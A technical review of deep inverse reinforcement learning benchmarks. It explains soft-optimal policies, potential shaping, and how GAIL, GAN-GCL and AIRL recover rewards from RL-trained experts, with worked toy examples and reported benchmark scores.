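# Recovering known rewards from RL-trained experts in deep inverse reinforcement learning benchmarks

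## Background: reward functions, imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical score for what an agent does, and a training algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with recordings (trajectories) of an expert, an agent that already does the task well, and looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Deep inverse reinforcement learning represents that reward with a neural network, so it can handle tasks with far too many states to list in a table, such as controlling a simulated robot.

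The usual reason to learn from demonstrations is that rewards are hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even pushing a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the robot has only camera pixels as input, and most real tasks are much messier. Demonstrations can be easier to collect. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest real-world application they know of, a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. It used a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

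Researchers cannot directly observe what human demonstrators, such as travellers, were trying to achieve. Most benchmarks therefore use an artificial expert. Researchers train an agent on a known reward and give the learning algorithm only the agent's trajectories. They can then compare the reward it recovers with the true one.

### States, values and advantages

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The dynamics give the probability of each next state s', and the reward function assigns a reward r(s, a, s') to the transition. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

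For example, a robot can be in one of two places, a hall or a charging dock. At each step it can stay or move to the other place, and its moves always succeed. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the dock and 0 for each step it begins in the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go to the dock and stay there.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy, the dock has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The hall has value 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent receives no reward for the step it takes to reach the dock. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the hall, Q is 9 for moving and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for staying one step before moving.

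Subtracting V from Q gives the advantage, which measures how much an action's expected return exceeds the policy's expected return in that state. In the hall, moving has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −0.9. At the dock, staying has an advantage of 0 and leaving has an advantage of −0.9. No action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy, since otherwise the agent could do better by taking that action more often.

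### Soft-optimal policies

A strictly optimal robot never dawdles in the hall. Real demonstrators do, and a model that gives their slips zero probability cannot fit the data at all. Much of modern inverse reinforcement learning therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, one that maximises reward plus the randomness (entropy) of its own actions. The solution has a simple form:

π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

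Here Q includes future entropy as well as future reward. The policy takes better actions with exponentially higher probability but still sometimes takes worse ones. Gleave and Toyer derive the exact form, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions, a smoothed maximum. The logarithm of an action's probability is therefore its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

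For the robot, the gap in Q between moving and staying in the hall is again 0.9, so it moves e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 times as often as it stays, or 71 per cent of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the gap to 9, and the robot then moves more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A strictly optimal robot would behave identically at both scales, so soft-optimal behaviour contains information about the size of rewards that strictly optimal behaviour lacks.

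Economists derived the same formula in a different way. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, Rawat and Rust explain, each person always picks the best option, but partly for reasons researchers do not observe, so the choices only look random to them.

### Imitation and reward inference

Imitation learning uses an expert's trajectories to learn a policy that acts as the expert does. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning in which a model learns to predict the expert's action from the state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the trajectories to infer a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour.

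Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference between copying an expert's actions and inferring its reward with a car that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy turns right where the expert turned right, but can fail at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that has inferred that fast roads and few stop signs are rewarded can still plan a route through that junction. Rawat and Rust give an economic example from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour offers little guide to what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates.

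In practice, imitation and inverse reinforcement learning overlap, because most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also produce a policy. They alternate between adjusting the reward and training a policy on the current reward. But a good policy does not prove that the learned reward is good. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed this early on in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

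A learner can match the expert's performance and still have the wrong reward weights. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as speed and distance to the next car, and the vector of weights has length at most 1. The expected return is then the same weighted sum, applied to the discounted totals of those features over time. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals, the two returns differ by at most ε for every allowed set of weights, including the true one.

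### Many rewards for one policy

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term "degeneracy" for the underlying problem that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. They proposed heuristics for choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones.

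In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's average feature totals. This distribution adds no preference among paths beyond what this match requires. When the dynamics are deterministic, paths with equal reward have equal probability, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely.

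This means the all-zero reward cannot explain every behaviour. A soft-optimal robot with no reward would stay and move equally often, not head for the dock 71 per cent of the time. The paper *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that constant rewards cannot account for every behaviour in the maximum-entropy framework.

Much ambiguity remains, however. Rawat and Rust note that one can always reproduce the expert perfectly by setting the reward equal to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For the robot, this gives a reward of −0.34 for moving to the dock or staying there, and −1.24 for staying in the hall or leaving the dock. This reward only restates the behaviour and doesn't identify the dock as the rewarded place. Different rewards can fit the same policy because the robot's policy has only two free numbers, one probability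 for each place, while a reward for each place and action has four. More data from the same expert would not help, because the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress.

### Potential shaping

A large part of this ambiguity has a precise form. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

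r̂(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Practitioners use this change, called potential shaping, to speed up training. If Φ is higher near the goal, the agent gets rewarded for steps toward the goal even before it has ever reached it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping does not change the optimal policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

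The proof is a telescoping sum, which Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, write out in a version that also covers potentials that change over time. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and add up the shaped rewards with their discounts:

Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]

= Σ γᵗrₜ + [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …]

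= Σ γᵗrₜ − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving only the Φ(s₀) term, which depends only on the start state. If episodes never end, the last term goes to zero because of discounting, provided Φ is bounded. If episodes end, Φ must be zero at the final state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start state by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best.

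The argument also holds for soft-optimal policies, because the entropy bonus depends only on the policy and shaping does not change it. Gleave and Toyer prove this by showing that shaping lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in a state, so the advantages and therefore the action probabilities stay the same.

If the hall has a potential of 0 and the dock a potential of 5, entering the dock adds a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the robot's reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 5, which is 4.5 after discounting to the time of entry, so the robot gains nothing by shuttling in and out to collect the bonus. The table compares the true reward with this shaped version and with a second one whose potential is the value function itself (9 for the hall, 10 for the dock).

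| Place and action | True reward | Shaped, Φ(dock) = 5 | Shaped, Φ = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dock, move | 1 | −4 | −0.9 |

All three columns give the same optimal policy and the same 71 per cent under soft optimality. The last column is the list of advantages from earlier. Only the true reward is state-only, meaning that it depends on the current state but not on the action or the next state. Without a reason to favour state-only rewards, a learner cannot choose between the columns from the robot's behaviour. The choice matters once the dynamics change and an action no longer leads where it used to.

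### Why benchmarks use experts with a known reward

When the experts are human, a recovered reward can be checked only against their behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The model also assigned penalties in seconds to turns and types of road, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment. These penalties are plausible, but no one can say whether the drivers weighed things that way, since their reward is not written down anywhere and they might well be unable to state it.

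A trained agent's reward is a piece of code. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the algorithm AIRL. Fu, Luo and Levine trained each expert on a reward they chose and hid that reward from the algorithm. The hidden function is the true reward, and the function the algorithm returns is the recovered reward. They compared AIRL with GAIL, an adversarial method for imitation alone.

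In this set-up, researchers know the reward on which the agent was trained, but they only assume that the agent acts optimally for it. Fu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly as part of the problem. The assumption is safe in a task with a handful of states, where a computer can calculate the soft-optimal policy almost exactly, but training a neural-network policy for a simulated robot may end well short of the optimum.

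Random mistakes do little harm because the entropy term allows for them, but consistent mistakes can distort the recovered reward. If the robot in the hall had never discovered the dock during training, it would ignore the dock in its trajectories, and even a flawless learner would recover a reward that wrongly gives the dock no value.

Researchers check recovered rewards in four ways. The imitation score is the true return of the policy that the algorithm trained together with the recovered reward. In the retraining test, researchers freeze the recovered reward, train a new agent on it in the same environment, and score that agent by the true reward. The transfer test is the same, except that the new agent trains in an environment with different dynamics. In a direct comparison, researchers measure the distance between the recovered and true rewards on a chosen, weighted set of transitions,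 called the coverage distribution.

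## How GAIL and AIRL learn from an expert

Early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms were slow because they had to solve a reinforcement learning problem after each small change to the reward. They needed the new best policy to check whether its behaviour had moved closer to the expert's. Solving the problem repeatedly is manageable on a road map, but for a simulated robot, each change would take a full training run.

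Adversarial methods avoid this by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. GAIL, GAN-GCL and AIRL all apply it to an expert's trajectories. Their training loops are nearly the same. They differ mainly in the formula for the second network's output, and that formula determines whether a usable reward remains when training ends.

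### The adversarial loop

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, break the loop into steps that repeat until the learner's behaviour stops changing:

1. Run the learner's current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, on a mixture of expert and learner data. Its output D is the probability that a given state and action came from the expert.
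3. Turn D into a reward for everything the learner just did, with higher rewards for more expert-like steps.
4. Update the policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The training loop never uses the true reward. The policy updates are deliberately small because the learned reward is noisy and changes each round. The original GAIL paper, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), used TRPO, a training algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The classifier can learn at a different pace. The worked example in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the shared code library imitation, makes 16 classifier updates per round.

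A well-trained classifier has a simple output. Let ρ_E(s, a) be how often the expert is in state s taking action a, as a share of all its steps, and let ρ_π(s, a) be the same share for the learner. (The technical name is the occupancy measure, and it usually discounts later steps.) The classifier's training objective is the average log probability it gives to the correct label, to which this state and action contribute

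ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and therefore

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

The second line is the classifier's logit, or log-odds. It is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner, and negative where the expert goes less often.

In the earlier example of the robot with a hall and a charging dock, the soft-optimal expert heads for the dock, or stays there, 71 per cent of the time. Over a long run, it therefore spends 71 per cent of its steps at the dock. An untrained learner that picks actions at random divides its steps evenly among the four combinations of place and action. The table shows the best possible classifier for this first round and the reward GAIL would derive from it.

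| Place and action | Expert's share of steps | Learner's share of steps | D | GAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, stay | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Dock, move | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Hall, move | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Hall, stay | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

### GAIL

GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D). (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so D is high for the learner and the policy minimises log D, which is equivalent.) With the best possible D, the reward equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which is always positive and is largest where the learner visits least often relative to the expert.

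In the first round this looks like a sensible reward for the robot. Staying at the dock earns the most and loitering in the hall earns the least, so the learner starts to spend more time at the dock. But the numbers measure the gap between the learner and the expert, and the gap closes as the learner improves. Once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, ρ_π equals ρ_E everywhere and

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_E) = 1/2

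for every state and action. The reward is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 for staying at the dock, for loitering in the hall and for everything else. A new agent trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer the dock. Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason, and *f-IRL* (2020) extends the point to related methods that match an expert's behaviour with an ordinary classifier.

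None of this counts against GAIL as an imitation method, since Ho and Ermon set out to avoid learning a reward. They proved that if the reward can be any function, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They then sought to match that measure directly. Apart from an optional entropy bonus, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E, which is zero only when the two are identical. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure, so at zero divergence the learner has the expert's policy and the user can discard the discriminator.

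In practice, training stops before the discriminator outputs exactly 1/2 everywhere. One could still freeze the discriminator and use it as a reward, but by then it has learned how the expert differs from one particular, nearly finished learner, and those differences may have little to do with the task.

### GAN-GCL

To keep a reward after training, one can build the learner's own probabilities into the classifier. A learner's policy is a network that gives the probability of any action on request, so the classifier has no need to estimate that half of the ratio. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a discriminator for whole trajectories τ:

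D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ))

Here π(τ) is the learner's probability of producing the trajectory τ. The program fills in this value, so only f has to be learned. The best possible classifier still outputs p_E(τ) / (p_E(τ) + π(τ)), where p_E(τ) is the expert's probability of producing the trajectory, so its f must equal log p_E(τ).

This is useful because the maximum-entropy model from the previous section makes trajectories with higher reward exponentially more likely. If the dynamics are deterministic, p_E(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z, where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp R over all possible trajectories. So f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z, the total reward minus a constant. A perfect imitator still drives D to 1/2, but f is no longer constant, because it must equal log π(τ), which differs between trajectories.

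Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to an existing method, guided cost learning, which fits the maximum-entropy model by maximum likelihood and estimates Z from sampled trajectories. Their paper was purely theoretical, and Fu and colleagues later built what they believe was the first working version, which they named GAN-GCL.

The method worked badly, mainly because its estimates have high variance. To estimate Z from the learner's trajectories, it has to weight each one by exp R(τ)/π(τ), which is a product of one factor per step. If each factor is 10 per cent too large, the weight after 100 steps is too large by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimate. The problem is worst when the learner rarely produces the high-reward trajectories that contribute most to Z, so Finn and colleagues mix the expert's demonstrations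 into the sample.

The classifier also has very few examples to learn from, because fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each contain 50,000 expert steps but only 50 trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. With 50 demonstrations, GAN-GCL was ineffective on all but the simplest of their four imitation tasks, balancing a pendulum.

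### AIRL

AIRL applies the same formula to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is the classifier's logit. Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)), the two denominators cancel:

log D − log(1 − D)

= log [exp f(s, a) / π(a|s)]

= f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) over the learner's own actions is the entropy of its policy. Maximising this reward therefore means maximising f plus entropy, which is the objective of a soft-optimal policy in the maximum-entropy model with f as the reward. The entropy bonus follows from the classifier's formula, so it doesn't have to be added separately.

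What f contains at the end of training follows in two steps. When the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 1/2 for every state and action, as in GAIL. But in AIRL's formula, D can only be 1/2 if exp f(s, a) equals π(a|s), and π is now the expert's policy π_E. Hence

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The second equality holds because, as in the previous section, a soft-optimal expert's log probability of an action is that action's advantage. So AIRL in this form recovers the expert's advantage function.

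Suppose the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1 in some state. At equilibrium, f is log 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for action 1 and log 0.1 ≈ −2.303 for action 2. The discriminator outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5 for action 1 and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5 for action 2, and the policy's reward, f − log π, is zero for both. The table shows what would happen if f stayed at these values but the learner's probabilities were different.

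| Learner's probabilities (action 1, action 2) | D | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64, 0.17 | 0.59, −1.61 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.48, 0.91 | −0.10, 2.30 |

A learner that takes action 1 too rarely gets a positive reward for it, and one that takes it too often gets a large reward for action 2. The policy settles only when it matches the expert's action probabilities, which is also GAIL's equilibrium. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that AIRL, like GAIL, minimises a divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, and GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two therefore have the same target as pure imitation methods, but AIRL also leaves a function f that is not flat.

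### Why the advantage rewards copying

At this point, f is little more than the expert's policy expressed as a reward. It is higher for action 1 than for action 2 by log 9 ≈ 2.2 because the expert takes action 1 nine times as often, and it contains no separate information about what action 1 achieves. For the robot, f is the log π reward from the previous section, which is −0.34 for moving to the dock or staying there and −1.24 for the other two choices.

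Training a new agent on f in the original environment would work well, because copying the expert is a good strategy there. But suppose someone rewires the robot so that "move" keeps it where it is and "stay" sends it to the other place. In the hall, f still gives −0.34 for "move" and −1.24 for "stay", so the best policy for f is now to issue "move" forever, which keeps the robot in the hall. With the true reward, the robot would learn to use "stay" to reach the dock. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily entangled reward because its value for each action depends on what was optimal under the training dynamics.

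*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) uses the near-equivalence between f and a policy. It builds the discriminator from two policies, the learner's previous one and a new one with adjustable parameters. Training this discriminator directly turns the new policy into the imitator, so the method needs no reinforcement learning step. This saves work if the aim is imitation, but it also shows that a discriminator of this kind needs to contain little information about goals.

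According to the imitation library's documentation, AIRL's expert must be stochastic. The equivalence also explains this requirement, because if an expert never takes some action, the logarithm of that action's probability is minus infinity, which no finite f can match.

Before the learner catches up with the expert, f does contain some information about places. Ghasemipour and colleagues give the best classifier's logit as log(ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a)), which covers how often each agent visits a state as well as what it does there. Setting this equal to AIRL's logit, f − log π, gives

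f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

where ρ(s) is the share of steps an agent spends in state s. Against the untrained robot, which spends half its time in each place, the last term adds 0.35 to f at the dock and subtracts 0.55 in the hall. So early in training f does mark the dock as a good place to be, but the term shrinks to zero as the learner starts to visit the dock as often as the expert does.

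Fu and colleagues describe a similar problem in practice. The learned reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on the learner's samples from the previous 20 rounds, not just the latest one.

### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

AIRL's answer to the copying problem is to restrict the form of f. In the full algorithm, f also depends on the next state s' and has two parts, each with its own learned function:

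f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The discriminator's formula and the training loop stay the same. Training the discriminator trains g and h together, and afterward the user keeps g as the recovered reward and discards h. The imitation library does this too, using the full f as the reward during training and g alone for later tests.

The last two terms have exactly the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. The reason for this choice is that the advantage is itself a shaped reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r is state-only, then Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s'), and the advantage is

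Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

The two formulas match term by term. The function h is meant to fit the value function V, which depends on where actions lead in the training environment. That should leave g with the immediate reward, which does not depend on the dynamics.

Lining up is not yet a proof, since two sums can be equal without their parts being equal. Fu and colleagues supply the missing step. Write d(s) = V(s) − h(s) for the error in h. If f equals the advantage on every possible transition from s to s', rearranging gives

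g(s) − r(s) + d(s) = γd(s')

The left side depends only on s, so if two different next states can follow the same s, d must have the same value at both. Suppose this links every state to every other, directly or through a chain of such pairs. Then d is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) − r(s) = −(1 − γ)c. So g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best.

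The robot meets all of these conditions, because it can reach both places from either one. Its four values of f give four equations:

- Hall, stay: g(hall) + 0.9 h(hall) − h(hall) = −1.24
- Hall, move: g(hall) + 0.9 h(dock) − h(hall) = −0.34
- Dock, stay: g(dock) + 0.9 h(dock) − h(dock) = −0.34
- Dock, move: g(dock) + 0.9 h(hall) − h(dock) = −1.24

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that h is 1 higher at the dock than in the hall. Subtracting the second from the third shows that g is also 1 higher at the dock, which is the true difference in reward. If g(hall) is 0, then g(dock) is 1, h(hall) is about 12.4 and h(dock) is about 13.4. The values of h are the soft values of the two places, and they are larger than the 9 and 10 of the previous section because they include future entropy. The same behaviour previously gave only a copy of the expert's policy, and it now gives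 the right reward because the reward is assumed to depend only on the state.

The split is useful only if g depends on the state alone. If g could also depend on the action, then g(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) with h = 0 would fit the expert just as well. Fu and colleagues tested both versions on small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward only in state 0. AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but a shaped advantage when g also depended on the action.

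However, a state-only g cannot represent a true reward that depends on the action, such as one that penalizes a robot for the energy it uses.

Random dynamics cause another difficulty because g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) depends on which state follows the action, while the expert's probability of choosing the action does not. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage when dynamics are random, and their proof that g recovers the reward covers only deterministic dynamics. The condition that links the states is also weaker under random dynamics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example that satisfies the condition but leaves the shaping undetermined.

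The proof also assumes that the discriminator is optimal, and therefore that the learner already imitates the expert perfectly. It doesn't bound the error in g when the imitation is good but imperfect, which is the best one can expect from neural networks on a simulated robot.

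## How benchmark experts are made and how well they are imitated

AIRL is guaranteed to recover the reward only if the learner matches the expert exactly. The imitation score shows how close the learner comes in practice, which depends on both the expert and the learning algorithm.

Fu and colleagues made their experts in the usual way. For each simulated robot task, they used TRPO to train a policy on the environment's built-in reward function, then recorded 50 demonstrations.

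Other papers differ in how many demonstrations they use and how much of each they keep. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced EAIRL, a variant of AIRL, and tested it on 20 demonstrations, also from a TRPO expert. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, used 11 trajectories per task and kept only every 20th step of each. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, subsampled their trajectories in the same way, and in one comparison used only four. They subsampled to make the task harder, because behaviour cloning already competes with GAIL when it has the full trajectories.

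How well an expert fits AIRL's model depends partly on the algorithm that trained it. Orsini and colleagues trained their running experts with SAC, which maximises reward plus entropy, so these experts should be fairly close to soft-optimal. TRPO normally maximises reward alone, and its policy keeps whatever randomness is left when training stops. AIRL's model treats that randomness as information about the size of the rewards, which it may not be.

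The experts are also not strictly optimal. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in their paper on the *imitation* code library, tested DAgger, an imitation algorithm that trains the learner on the expert's actions in states the learner reaches. The learner averaged 4172 on a running task where the expert averaged 3465. It could not have clearly outscored an optimal expert.

### What the true rewards contain

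Most of these benchmarks use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Half-Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, Hopper has one, Walker has two, and Swimmer is a chain of links in a fluid. The actions are torques at the joints. The standard reward for a step has up to three parts:

reward = forward speed − c × (sum of squared actions) + survival bonus

The survival bonus is a constant reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen over. Half-Cheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, and their episodes always run to full length.

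These rewards combine forward speed, which is approximately a property of the state, with an action penalty, which varies with the force the robot applies even when the state is the same. None of them is therefore purely state-only, so the proof that AIRL recovers a state-only reward does not strictly cover them. This is Qureshi and colleagues' main objection to state-only AIRL.

How much a state-only reward loses should depend on c. Gym, the software package that distributes the standard tasks, sets c to 0.1 for Half-Cheetah and 0.0001 for Swimmer, so a state-only reward should lose almost nothing on Swimmer.

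### Scores in the original experiments

Fu and colleagues averaged each score over five runs.

| Policy | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (TRPO) | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
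| Random | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks because each task has its own scale. With the random policy set to 0 and the expert to 1, GAIL scores 0.89 and AIRL 0.82 on Ant, while GAIL scores 0.94 and AIRL 1.01 on Half-Cheetah. Fu and colleagues call the difference between the two methods negligible and acknowledge that such an experiment amounts to testing on the training set.

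These AIRL scores come from the version whose reward may depend on the action. Fu and colleagues chose it because they were not trying to transfer the reward in this experiment. According to the theory, however, this version recovers the expert's advantage function, not the true reward. The state-only version, which has the theoretical guarantee of recovering the reward, does about as well on Swimmer (0.97) but drops to 0.67 on Half-Cheetah. This fits the larger action cost in Half-Cheetah.

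Qureshi and colleagues found a much bigger drop when they ran the same comparison. On Half-Cheetah, their expert scored 2140, AIRL with a state-action reward scored 1826, and state-only AIRL scored 121. On Ant, the three scores were 935, 646 and 271. They attribute the drop to the missing action penalty, and report that agents trained on state-only rewards move aggressively and sometimes flip over.

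That can't be the full explanation, because their state-only version also fell behind on Swimmer (33 against 50). The same method also reached half of the expert's raw score on Half-Cheetah in one paper and only 6 per cent in the other. Qureshi and colleagues used fewer demonstrations and a different expert, and either could have contributed, but neither paper isolates the cause.

Orsini and colleagues found that imitation works almost as well when the discriminator receives only states as when it also receives actions, so withholding actions does not by itself ruin imitation. A more likely cause of poor imitation is AIRL's formula for the discriminator, which can settle at 1/2 only if f equals log π_E(a|s). When the true reward includes an action cost, a state-only g and a shaping term h generally cannot produce this f, so the learned reward keeps pushing the policy away from the expert.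 An ordinary state-only discriminator avoids this problem because it can output 1/2 everywhere.

Orsini and colleagues also tested the two parts of AIRL's discriminator that are meant to help recover the reward. The shaping term made little difference to the imitation score. Including log π(a|s) in the discriminator lowered the score significantly, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. Someone tuning AIRL for its imitation score would have good reason to remove both.

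### How episode endings give the task away

A Hopper episode ends when the agent falls. The agent earns nothing after that, which has the same effect as a reward of zero on every later step, so it matters a great deal whether the learned reward is usually positive or negative.

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. Every extra step therefore adds to the return, so the agent learns to prolong the episode, whatever the expert was trying to do. This helps on Hopper, where a robot that stays upright collects a survival bonus.

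Kostrikov and colleagues measured how well an agent can do with a flat reward. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, which gives the reward that GAIL is left with after perfect imitation, and trained an agent on it. With no demonstrations and no learned reward, the agent still scored around 1000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved with demonstrations. The flat reward helped because Hopper episodes can end early. It would not help the robot choose between the hall and the dock.

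The same bias does harm if the expert wants to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. Suppose the learner instead goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and only then to the goal. The best discriminator for this learner gives the following rewards:

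- Start to midpoint makes up half of the steps for both, so D = 1/2 and the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69.
- Midpoint to goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is log 3 ≈ 1.10.
- Midpoint to start never occurs in the expert's data, so D = 0 and the reward is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78. The detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44. The learner therefore earns more by taking the detour, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as one the expert never takes. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last.

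Some implementations use log D instead, which is always negative, so the agent tries to end the episode as soon as it can. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

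To fix this, they add an explicit "episode over" state, called an absorbing state, to both the expert's and the learner's trajectories. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other, so the end of an episode is no longer automatically worth zero. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a block as fast as possible, using 600 human demonstrations. With GAIL's positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while their full method, which includes the absorbing state, learned the task quickly.

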